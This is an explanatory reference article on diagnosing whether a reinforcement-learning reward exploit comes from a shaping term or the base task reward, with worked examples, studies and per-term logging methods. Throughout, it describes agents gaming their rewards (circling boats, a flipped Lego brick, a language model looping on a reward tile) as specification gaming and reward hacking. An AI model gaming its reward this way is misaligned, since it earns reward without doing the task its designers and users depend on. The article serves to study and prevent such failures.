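# Diagnosing whether a reward exploit comes from the shaping term or the base objective

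## Shaped rewards, exploits and the possible causes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, the reward. The designer writes the reward, which is the agent's only description of the task. Designers often combine a task reward, given for success, with "shaping" rewards that guide the agent while it is learning. Sometimes the trained agent collects plenty of reward without doing the task. For example, a cycling agent rides in circles, or a robot arm tips a block over instead of stacking it. The fault may lie in the shaping reward, in the task reward, or outside the reward altogether. Each of these needs a different repair, so the designer has to find the fault before changing anything.

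### Agents, returns and sparse rewards

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s', with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and pays a reward. A run from a starting state to an end is an episode. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state, and it may include chance. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with a factor γ per step that discounts the later ones:

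G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy is its expected return, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Training pushes the agent towards higher-value policies but often doesn't reach an optimal one.

The same terms apply to training language models. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model itself. Most training code sets γ to 1 because every response ends. The reward typically comes once, after the last token, such as a 1 for a correct final answer.

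A sparse reward is given only when the agent completes the task. It appeals to designers because they need to specify only what counts as finished. But as Müller and Kudenko (2026) explain in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, all unsuccessful episodes have the same return. Until the agent reaches the goal by luck, the reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from aimless wandering. After the first success, the agent still has to work out which of its many actions led to the reward.

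A designer who deletes the shaping at the first sign of trouble may give up a large gain in performance. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on DoorKey-8×8, a small grid world in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square. Agents trained on the sparse reward alone succeeded in 2.3% of episodes. Success rose to 97.6% when a language model wrote shaping terms and revised them using diagnostics from short training runs.

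### Adding a shaping term

Write R for the base objective, or task reward: the reward meant to say what the task is, before anyone adds anything to help learning. Write F for the shaping term. The agent trains on the shaped reward, R + F, while the designer still judges the result by R, which is how Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the arrangement. A return is a sum, so it splits exactly into one part for each term:

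G(R + F) = G(R) + G(F)

Here the per-term returns are G(R), the discounted sum of the task rewards alone over the episode, and G(F), the discounted sum of the shaping rewards alone. If F is itself a sum of several bonuses and penalties, each has its own return. A high total can come from a high G(R) and a modest G(F), or from a G(R) of zero and a large G(F).

Per-term returns measure only reward, so a designer also needs a success metric, which measures whether the agent did the task and is not part of the training reward. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends tracking success and the individual reward components alongside the total, because every reward term creates an incentive, and a wrong sign, poor scaling or a forgotten failure condition can produce high returns without success. From here on, an exploit means behaviour that doesn't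 do the task but earns more of the training reward than the intended behaviour does.

The standard example is a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) first rewarded their agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. They reported, in a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The agent received a reward for the part of each lap that approached the goal and no penalty for the part that moved away from it.

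The remedy is to charge for moving away exactly what the agent earned by approaching. Give every state a score Φ(s), a rough estimate of how promising it is, and pay the agent the change in score:

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

A term of this form is potential-based shaping, and Φ is the potential. In Klassen's small version of the bicycle problem, which has no discounting, successive positions score 0, 3, 6 and 9, so a step forward pays 3 and the same step back costs 3. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a potential-based term leaves the optimal policies of the task unchanged, and that no other form of added term guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment. (In tasks that end, the guarantee also needs conditions on the final states; setting Φ to zero there is the usual way to meet them.)

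Potential-based shaping is easy to confuse with direct shaping, which is more common. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of robot locomotion, compares the two. Direct shaping gives the agent the current value of Φ as reward at every step, while potential-based shaping rewards improvement in Φ. Under direct shaping, an agent can collect reward indefinitely by staying in a state where Φ is high.

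Most shaping in practice is not potential-based. According to Wang and colleagues, it usually consists of rule-of-thumb bonuses for subgoals, such as +0.2 for picking up a key, and the shaping terms in their own experiments were not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy either. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) surveyed 19 publications and judged that 13 used shaping, with rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles or not changing lanes. It examined eight of those 13 closely. None of the eight described which part of its reward was shaping and which was the true objective, or discussed whether the shaping changed the optimal policy.

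Yang and colleagues list extra rewards used in language-model training for response length, format, style, grammar and step-by-step progress. They warn that each additional reward gives the policy something new to exploit. Unlike a potential-based term whose conditions hold, a bonus for a well-formatted answer can change which complete answer scores highest.

### A running example

A problem with four cells is enough to show every test in this reference at work. The cells lie in a line:

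S – C – D – G

The agent starts at S and moves one cell left or right per step, with γ = 0.9. The task reward R is 1 for reaching G, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The designer worries that the agent will not find G by chance, so they add a shaping term F, a bonus of 0.3 each time the agent enters C, which is on the way to G.

The agent should walk right three times, but it learns to step in and out of C forever. It never reaches G, so a success metric that counts arrivals at G stays at zero while the agent collects the shaping bonus every second step. Like the first bicycle reward, the bonus adds reward for a move in the right direction and subtracts nothing when the agent reverses. No potential with Φ(G) = 0 would produce this bonus.

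The cause of the exploit is obvious in a world this small, but much less obvious when the reward has a dozen terms, the states are camera images, and the designer sees only a rising training curve and a robot behaving oddly.

### What may have gone wrong, and what to repair

**Shaping artifact.** The exploit pays only because of the shaping term. Under R alone it would earn no more than the intended behaviour. The loop around C is a shaping artifact, and so is the circling bicycle. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a review by researchers at DeepMind, put the boat-racing game Coast Runners under the same heading. The agent there got a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track and went round in circles hitting the same ones. (That reading takes finishing the race as the task, which one can dispute.)

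The designer needs to change F but can leave R as it is. The designer can remove F, grant it only once per episode, or rewrite it in potential-based form. Granting it once is the least certain fix. Wang and colleagues point out that a one-time bonus stops the agent from accumulating reward by repetition but can still change which route it prefers.

An artifact can be subtle. In one of the driving papers in the 2021 survey, Jaritz and colleagues admitted that their cars did not find the best racing lines, in part because "the car will always try to remain in the track center", as the reward encouraged it to do. The cars still drove round the track, but worse than they could have, and an observer without a separate measure of performance might never have noticed.

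A **base flaw** is an error in the task reward itself, so the exploit would still be rewarded if every shaping term were removed. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and was much easier than stacking. This was a base flaw because the designers had used that height to define the outcome they wanted, and the block could meet the definition without being stacked.

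If the flaw is in the base objective, the designer needs to change R. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. Changing the shaping instead would lose its guidance without fixing the flaw. Potential-based shaping doesn't prevent the exploit either, because Ng and colleagues' theorem shows that it preserves the optimal policies of R. If flipping the block is optimal under R, it remains optimal under R plus any potential-based term.

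The shaping term and the base objective can both be at fault for the same exploit. Suppose the designers of the Lego task had also given the arm a bonus for every contact with the red block. Flipping the block repeatedly would then score well on both terms. A designer who fixed only one term would see the behaviour persist, perhaps in a slightly altered form, and might wrongly conclude that the fixed term had not been at fault.

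In a subtler mixed case, the task reward neither favours nor discourages the bad behaviour. The 2021 driving survey, following Amodei and colleagues, notes that leaving something out of a reward "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. Suppose the task reward R rewards a car for arriving on time but omits passenger comfort, and the shaping term F adds a bonus for passing other vehicles. A car that weaves through traffic and still arrives on time loses nothing under R and gains under F. Strictly, this is a shaping artifact, because without the bonus the weaving gets no extra reward. But R still omits comfort, and the next shaping term may also encourage uncomfortable driving, so it makes sense to repair both R and F.

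A **learning failure** is bad behaviour that earns less training reward than the intended behaviour would. No reward term favours it, so it is not an exploit. The agent has not found anything better. For example, an agent might wander around DoorKey-8×8 without touching the key. The remedies are more exploration, longer training, a different algorithm, or more informative shaping, and the last is nearly the opposite of the remedy for a shaping artifact.

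This can happen even when the reward is sound. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), on shaping for navigation, points out that adding a constant to Φ in potential-based shaping affects how the agent learns, even though it does not change the optimal policy. Ng and colleagues' guarantee is about the policy the agent would reach if learning succeeded completely.

Readers often can't tell from published results whether a failure came from the learning or from the reward. Only three of the eight driving papers with shaping reported returns, and most compared their policies on other measures, such as how often the car crashed. As the survey observes, this obscures how much of the crashing came from imperfect optimisation and how much from the reward itself.

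A learning failure can also hide an exploit that a better learner would find. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites an agent in Half-Cheetah, a popular simulated running task, that discovered a cartwheeling motion. The motion exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. It had always been possible, but weaker optimisation had not found it.

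**A bug in the environment.** The reward may be reasonable even though the environment has a fault. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but exploited a fault in the simulated physics, hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. A reward for forward movement might work well enough in a simulator with correct friction and contact. The remedy is to fix the simulator or forbid the impossible move, then retrain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests first checking a suspected simulator bug by seeing whether a scripted policy, with no learning, can reproduce the behaviour.

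There is no sharp line between a faulty environment and a faulty reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. It separates cases where a system games its training signal from cases where it breaks the intended constraints of its environment, but describes its groups as somewhat overlapping. If a robot learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task, one engineer may say that the sensor is defective and another that the reward should never have relied on it. Both could be right, and fixing either the sensor or the reward might solve the problem.

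Simple coding errors can occur with any of the causes listed. When Wang and colleagues examined shaping functions written by a language model, one of the two most common failures was code that used the interface incorrectly, so the term computed something other than what was intended. A shaping term can therefore be at fault even when the idea behind it is sound. The agent learns from the term as implemented, so any test has to examine that version.

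### Why "reward hacking" does not name the culprit

Researchers often call all these exploits reward hacking, and Skalse and colleagues gave the phrase its first formal definition. They compare two reward functions in the same environment: a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and a proxy, which the agent optimises. Let J₁(π) be the value of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its value under the proxy. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π' such that

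J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π').

In words, some change of policy looks like an improvement by the proxy and is a deterioration by the true reward.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, the pair of rewards is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, and the true reward ranks them the opposite way. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because the two rewards never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

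The definition also fits the four-cell example. If R is the true reward and R + F is the proxy, looping around C is better than walking to G by the proxy but worse by the true reward, so the pair is hackable. The Lego task is hackable too. Its true reward is the stacking that the designers wanted but never managed to write down, and its proxy is the height of the block's bottom face. Flipping the block is better by the proxy but worse by the true reward. The first case is a shaping artifact and the second is a base flaw, but the definition doesn't distinguish them because it compares whole reward functions, and J₂ is a single number for the whole proxy that doesn't separate each term's contribution.

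Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or they rank all policies identically. Almost any realistic proxy is therefore hackable in this sense, even before an agent is trained on it. This result is a useful warning about proxies in general, but it provides little evidence about any particular failure.

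Applying the definition twice, first to the designer's intention and R and then to R and R + F, may not recover the missing detail. The second comparison is feasible because both functions exist as code. The first needs the intention in the form of a reward function, and a designer who had that would presumably have used it. Skalse and colleagues also note that unhackability is not transitive, so even if both pairs are unhackable, the intention and R + F can still be hackable. In the weaving car example, R scores two ways of driving equally although the designer would prefer one, and F scores the other higher.

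*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) avoids ambiguity about whether an exploit comes from the shaping term or the base objective. It adopts the proxy and true rewards of Skalse and colleagues and builds a known gap between them. The agent also needs shaping to learn in reasonable time, and the study uses only potential-based shaping so that the shaping does not become a second, uncontrolled source of divergence. Most designers face the problem only after an agent is misbehaving, and with a shaping term that has no such guarantee.

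## Deciding which part of the reward is the task

Whether an exploit is a shaping artifact or a base flaw depends on which terms count as R and which count as F, and designers seldom mark the difference in the code. In the four-cell example, the 0.3 bonus for entering C is a shaping term because the designer added it only to lead the agent towards G. If C were instead a checkpoint the agent had to visit on its way, and the designer counted the bonus as part of the task, the same code would produce the same loop around C, but the exploit would be a base flaw because looping increases the task reward. The designer can fix the shaping artifact by deleting the bonus, but in the checkpoint version that would delete part of the task, so the designer has to rewrite R so that it rewards only one visit to C.

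### The goal, the task reward and the training reward

It helps to distinguish three things: the intended goal (which may exist only in the designer's head), the task reward R meant to express it, and the training reward R + F. A base flaw is a mismatch between the goal and R, while a shaping artifact is a mismatch between R and R + F.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small test worlds, each with a reward that the agent receives and a hidden "performance function" that scores what the designers really want. As with the true and proxy rewards of Skalse and colleagues, comparing the two can't identify which reward term caused a gap between them.

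Much of the literature doesn't separate R from F. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" for the reward design, the training environment and any auxiliary rewards together. That is reasonable if the question is whether the agent will do what people want, but it doesn't help a designer find which line of code to change. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* acknowledges that the boundary "is not always clear" when nobody has stated the true objective. It confidently identifies shaping in 13 driving papers and lists two more as arguable.

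### CoastRunners

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), its researchers trained an agent on this score because they assumed it would reflect finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

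The researchers had added no bonus. Using a game's score as the reward was the standard convention, as Dharna and colleagues point out. On this reading, R is the score, F is zero, and the exploit comes from a flaw in the base objective. OpenAI proposed learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback on the agent's episodes, or training on many similar games so that the agent might infer that the aim of a race is to finish. These remedies fit this reading because each replaces or supplements the score as the statement of the task.

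Krakovna and colleagues call the same points a shaping reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) read the game in much the same way in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, treating the targets as a means to completing laps. On this reading, the task is to finish the race and the points are F. A third reading applies when researchers use games only to compare learning algorithms. Krakovna and colleagues observe that it doesn't matter in that case whether the agent gets its score through a loophole.

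| What is the task? | R | F | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score, as a stand-in for racing | Target points | None | Base flaw | Replace the score |
| Finishing the race | A finishing reward, not in the code | Target points | Shaping artifact | Write R, then remove or rewrite the points |
| A high score for its own sake | Target points | None | No exploit | None |

On the second reading, all the points are shaping, so removing the shaping leaves the agent with no reward. The agent would probably stop circling, but it would also have no reason to race, and the designer would learn nothing about R because there was no R. Someone has to write a reward for finishing before the test can be informative. The first two readings therefore both require writing that reward first, and they differ mainly over whether it should also include the targets as guidance.

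The diagnosis is much easier once someone has written the task down, because nobody then has to argue about what the points were for. A small version of the game shows this. In the boat race that Leike and colleagues built, an agent moves around a square track, gaining 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and losing 1 point for every step. Stepping on and off a single tile earns as much as sailing laps. The hidden performance function counts net clockwise progress, which stays at zero while the agent steps back and forth. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that ten agents trained on net progress behaved well, whereas an agent trained on the tile reward alone finds the exploit by itself. If net progress is R, the tile reward is at fault.

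### The flipped Lego brick

The original experiment by Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) suggests that the shaping term, rather than the base objective, led a robot arm to flip a Lego brick instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues use the case to illustrate a badly specified outcome, which makes it look like a flaw in the base objective. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, the 2017 paper, describes training a simulated arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The task reward was 1 when the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise. Random movements almost never stack two bricks, and agents that began with both bricks on the table learned nothing from this reward alone. The researchers therefore added rewards for the earlier stages.

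| Stage | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point between the fingertips is close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1.0 |

The fullest version also gave smoothly increasing rewards as the hand approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second. When both bricks started on the table, only this version led to stacking.

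The grasp condition assumes, as Popov and colleagues state in their table, that the brick can be 3 cm up only if the arm is holding it. While they were designing the rewards, one version of the code measured the height from the wrong reference point on the brick. Flipping the brick raised that point far enough to trigger the grasping reward. This reward was a fixed amount for passing a threshold, although the later retelling might suggest that it grew with height.

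So the fault was in F, and the fix is to measure from the right point and retrain. Krakovna and colleagues propose a fuller definition of a stacked brick, but stacking already had its own term, and nothing in the original paper suggests this term was wrong.

The same line of code would be a flaw in the base objective in a different experiment. Popov and colleagues also trained the arm on grasping alone, with a reward of 1 for lifting the brick above 3 cm and no other reward. The height check is the entire task reward in that experiment, so a wrong reference point would corrupt R.

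In the table, however, a stacked brick earns 1.0 per step and a flipped one 0.25, so flipping the brick earns less than stacking it. With these values, the flip is strictly a learning failure that a faulty shaping term made likely, because the agent found an easy 0.25 and didn't go on to learn stacking. The values may have been different when the failure occurred, since the researchers were still designing the components, but the grasping reward is the term to fix in either case.

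### How often experts misstate the task

The designers in both cases were experienced researchers. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how often people trained in reinforcement learning write a reward that changes the task. Their 30 participants came from four US research universities, and 17 were PhD students. All had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a class that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and the people who trained the ten best agents received a cash bonus.

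The task was Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The sparse reward that matches this goal is 1 for each step when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Participants could set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

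For every submitted reward, Booth and colleagues computed an approximately optimal policy and checked whether it did as well on the task as the optimal policy for the sparse reward. They repeated the check for the different placements of food and water. Of the submitted rewards, 53% failed in at least one placement. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% passed, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners. A reward can therefore match the task in the world where its designer tested it but not in a slightly larger one.

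Almost all participants (97%) used shaping, although every algorithm available to them could learn from the sparse reward. Most (83%) set the numbers by ranking how good each state seemed, and far fewer considered what a policy would accumulate over time. One participant reasoned that being hungry but not thirsty was fairly good and gave it 0.3 per step. Being fed but thirsty got −0.35, being both hungry and thirsty got −1, and being neither got 1. This reward produces another version of the loop around C. The optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step, because the agent might become thirsty on the way to the food.

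The 53% comes from a study that used one toy world and gave participants an hour, so it doesn't estimate how often rewards are wrong in practice. Participants also knew the task and its exact measure, R, so all their mistakes came from adding to R. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that the true measure is hard to state in many problems. Designers working on those problems can get R wrong as well as make the same shaping mistakes.

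### Fixing the task reward before testing

Booth and colleagues advise designers to define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* likewise recommends defining the true reward and the shaping separately and reporting the return from each version.

Before running any diagnostic test, the designer should write down the task reward R as code, along with a separate success metric. All other terms in the training reward then make up the shaping term F.

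If the designer waits for the results before deciding which terms are the task and which are shaping, it is too easy to move the line between them. Someone who removes a bonus and sees the exploit continue can always decide that another term was shaping too. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* sensibly suggests that designers may tune F by trial and error, but should change R in response to an agent's behaviour only if they have learned something from it about what they want. In the paper's survey, all eight teams that explained how they had designed their rewards had adjusted weights or terms until the agent behaved satisfactorily.

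The success metric needs to be independent of R. If the arm's grasping reward and its grasping success rate use the same wrong point on the brick, every flip counts as a success and the metric doesn't reveal the flaw. Having a person check camera images now and then would be better. For CoastRunners, the metric could simply be whether and when the boat crossed the finish line.

Recording both numbers sometimes shows that a supposed exploit may not be one. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into a text version of the boat race without training them on it. GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off one arrow tile, which they treat as reward hacking. But it averaged 9.43 points of visible reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which sailed laps, averaged 24.07. The visible reward was no higher for GPT-5-mini's behaviour than for the intended one, so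 in the terms used here the behaviour is closer to a learning failure than to an exploit.

A designer can also check R against people's judgments before training anything. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested a score for how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences among behaviours. In a study of 11 people, again using Hungry Thirsty, access to the score raised by 41% the rate at which they picked rewards that produced good policies. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) found higher task success and a 30% lower perceived workload when people used the same score to tune rewards for a simulated moon lander. Neither study tried to separate R from F, but a designer could apply the score to R alone to look for a flaw in the base objective before adding F.

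### Terms that could go on either side

Some terms are hard to place because the designer may want what they describe for itself or only for its effects. The distinction matters because mistakenly including a means in R can do great damage. Marklund and colleagues show this with a three-state example. The agent waits in a start state, passes through a middle state that costs 1, reaches a final state with a large reward, and returns to the start. If the wait averages 100 steps and the final reward is 100, one cycle takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

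Suppose the designer gives the middle state a reward of 5 because it leads to the final one. Going round earns about 1.03 per step, but staying in the middle state earns 5. The best policy under the new reward is to stay there, which earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible average. If the designer wrote the 5 into R, comparing R with R + F will never reveal the mistake.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, offer a way to decide which reward terms belong to the task. The designer lists the objectives and asks why each one matters, repeating the question until the answers are things that matter in themselves. For example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, and choosing fuel-efficient routes matters because it saves money. The designer then looks for ways to measure these underlying objectives, such as trip duration in seconds,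 and adds shaping only if the measures don't give the agent enough to learn from.

A penalty on a robot's motor effort belongs in R if somebody pays for the electricity or the worn joints. It belongs in F if the designer added it because low effort tends to produce a smoother walk. If the robot learns to stand still and save energy, R has the wrong balance between walking and energy in the first case, and the shaping is too strong in the second. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* notes that a fuel cost could discourage a car from accelerating to avoid a collision, but that with correct weights the collision penalty would be far larger. Giving up real benefits for shaping reward cannot improve the overall result, though giving up some of one real benefit for more of another can.

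**Time penalties.** Leike and colleagues subtract 1 point per step in their grid worlds to encourage the agent to finish sooner. To decide whether such a penalty belongs in R, the designer can imagine two successful episodes, one slower than the other, and ask whether anyone would pay more for the faster one. For a delivery robot the answer is probably yes, so the penalty is part of R. In the boat race every episode lasts equally long, so the penalty lowers every policy's return by the same amount, and it doesn't matter whether the designer puts it in R or in the shaping term.

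**Safety penalties** may need to be split between R and F. A heavy penalty for collisions can teach a car that drives badly not to drive at all, so *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. If the true penalty is 100 and the current one is 10, R contains −100 per collision and F contains +90. A car that crashes too readily at this stage may be responding to F, even though the designer never added an explicit bonus. Other safety requirements don't belong in either term. In one of the worlds that Leike and colleagues built, a robot must stay out of the water even while it is learning, and they state this as a constraint alongside the reward. A designer who does the same should count violations in the success metric.

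If people still disagree about whether a term is part of the base objective or shaping, the designer can run the diagnosis both ways. Often the result will be the same, and they don't need to settle the disagreement yet. If the results differ, the people responsible for the system have to decide what they want from it, because they can't learn that from more training runs.

A reward model learned from human choices may not have separate shaping and task terms. Marklund and colleagues analyse a common method that infers rewards from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour. If people choose partly by what they expect to happen next, the method can assign reward to promising states as well as to good outcomes, and it combines both in a single number. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to a key and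 never collected it. The designer can't delete the shaping from such a reward, but can still write a separate R, such as the game's own points, and compare the learned reward with that.

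## Recording what each reward term pays

Once the designer has written R, F and the success metric as code, the easiest test is to record how much reward each term contributes while the agent trains. Training code often adds the terms together at each step and passes on only the sum. Even the standard episode recorder in Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments, records the total reward and episode length but not the separate terms.

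### Logging the reward as a vector

The designer first changes the reward function so that it returns every named term as well as the sum. If F consists of several bonuses and penalties, each needs its own entry, because a large bonus and a large penalty that nearly cancel would look harmless as a single number. The training code then keeps running totals for each episode:

```
start of episode:
    for each term k:
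        raw[k] = paid[k] = disc[k] = fired[k] = 0
    received = 0
    t = 0

each step:
    total = 0
    for each term k:
        x = value of term k at this step
        y = weight[k] * x
        raw[k]   += x
        paid[k]  += y
        disc[k]  += gamma^t * y
        fired[k] += 1 if x is not 0
        total    += y
    check that total equals the environment's reward
    received += reward passed to the learning algorithm
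    t += 1

end of episode:
    save raw, paid, disc, fired, received,
         t, success, reason for ending
```

The raw sums measure the agent's behavior, and the weighted sums measure the reward it received for that behavior. If the designer halves a term's weight midway through training, its weighted sum halves even if the agent behaves exactly as before, while its raw sum stays the same. The count of non-zero steps is useful for bonuses that are usually zero, but it provides little information about a smooth term, such as a penalty for distance from the goal, which is non-zero at almost every step.

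In the four-cell example, suppose the training code cuts episodes off after 20 steps. The log for the intended walk and for the loop around C would look like this:

| | Walks to G | Loops around C |
|---|---|---|
| Episode length | 3 | 20 |
| Times the bonus fires | 1 | 10 |
| Return from R, undiscounted | 1 | 0 |
| Return from F, undiscounted | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Return from R, discounted | 0.81 | 0 |
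| Return from F, discounted | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| Total, discounted | 1.11 | 1.39 |
| Reached G | Yes | No |

Undiscounted sums are easier to read, but discounted sums match the return as defined for this problem, and the two can rank behaviors differently. With a bonus of 0.15 instead of 0.3, the loop would earn more than the walk undiscounted (1.5 against 1.15) but less discounted (0.69 against 0.96). An agent that looped anyway would be doing worse by its own training reward, so the loop would be a learning failure, but a designer with only the undiscounted log would mistake it for an exploit.

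Discounted sums also provide a check on potential-based shaping. When the code adds up γΦ(s') − Φ(s) over an episode of T steps, the scores of the states in between cancel and leave

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential Φ is zero at the end of every episode, all episodes that start in s₀ have the same discounted shaping return, −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. If the logged shaping return from a given start state rises during training, either the code doesn't compute the intended formula or episodes are stopping at a time limit in states where Φ is not zero.

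Checking that the terms add up to the reward is worthwhile because logged terms can be wrong. Gymnasium's documentation for *Ant*, a simulated four-legged robot, lists two relevant bugs that version 5 fixed. The entry for the large-action penalty sometimes contained the contact-force penalty instead, which a sum check could have caught. The environment also gave the "healthy" bonus at every step, even when the robot was unhealthy. A sum check can miss this kind of error because the terms may still add up, but comparing the number of bonuses with the number of healthy steps would expose it.

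### Tools that keep the terms apart

Robotics frameworks now do much of this automatically. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a simulation framework in which designers define a reward as separate named terms, which a "reward manager" combines. The framework has logging hooks for each term's contribution and for the condition that ended the episode. *mjlab* (2026) presents a lighter framework with the same design. According to its *Rewards* documentation page, the manager multiplies each term by its weight and, by default, by the length of a time step. It logs a figure for each term at the end of the episode.

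The success metric belongs in a separate part of the framework from the reward terms. mjlab's *Metrics* describes quantities that the code records alongside the rewards but doesn't add to the training signal. A metric is normally averaged over the episode, but the designer can keep only its last value, which suits a yes-or-no measure such as whether the robot is standing at the end.

By default, mjlab divides each term's sum by the episode duration, so it logs a rate instead of a return, which can mislead. If the divisor is the actual length of the episode, a survival bonus of 1 per second appears as 1.0 whether the robot stays up for two seconds or twenty. An exploit that prolongs the episode could then leave the curve flat. Multiplying the rate by the same duration recovers the sum.

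The other default is to drop terms with a weight of zero. The code in LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* deletes them before training starts, and the reward loop reproduced in neverorfrog's *task layer* notes on mjlab skips them. A designer who switches off a suspicious bonus therefore also loses the record of how often the agent would have earned it, unless they add the same quantity as a metric.

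Gymnasium's Ant returns the individual reward terms at every step in a dictionary called `info`, but the designer has to add them up. MO-Gymnasium's *Wrappers* documents a recorder for environments whose reward is a vector. The recorder stores the episode length and two arrays, one of undiscounted returns and one of discounted returns. Its discount factor is 1 by default, so the two arrays are identical unless the designer sets a lower value. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library can also keep a separate running sum for each of several named rewards.

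Systems that use language models to write rewards also depend on records of each reward term. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) prompted GPT-4 to write reward code for simulated robots that returned the individual terms in a dictionary alongside the total. The system tracked every term and the task score at checkpoints during training, then gave GPT-4 those numbers as text before it revised the code. When GPT-4 received only the task score, the average result on one of the two task groups fell by 28.6%. The per-term numbers therefore helped GPT-4 improve rewards, but the experiment did not test whether they helped it identify the true cause of any exploit.

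*DrEureka* (2024), a follow-up on transferring simulated skills to real robots, includes an example of such feedback. Over ten checkpoints, the balance term rose from 8.28 to 179.91 and the height term from 12.29 to 222.18, while the penalty for jerky actions grew from −1.30 to −72.17. The total rose from 19.26 to 329.93, which matches the sum of the terms to within rounding. Such growth can come from better balance at each step or just from longer episodes, so the designer also has to check the episode length.

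The prompt in *DrEureka* also includes advice on reading the numbers, some of which would be risky to follow in a diagnosis. It tells the model to rescale any term that is much larger than the others, but a large term may not be the one that drives the agent's choices. It also treats a nearly constant term as one that the algorithm can't optimise as written, but the designer should expect the discounted return of a correct potential-based term to be flat.

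### Patterns that point to a cause

**Shaping return rises while success stays low or falls.** A shaping artifact usually produces this pattern. Wang and colleagues found it in DoorKey-8×8, where a language model had written a bonus of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and accumulated a high reward, but reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. The bonus did not depend on progress toward the goal, so any fifty steps forward earned 1.0.

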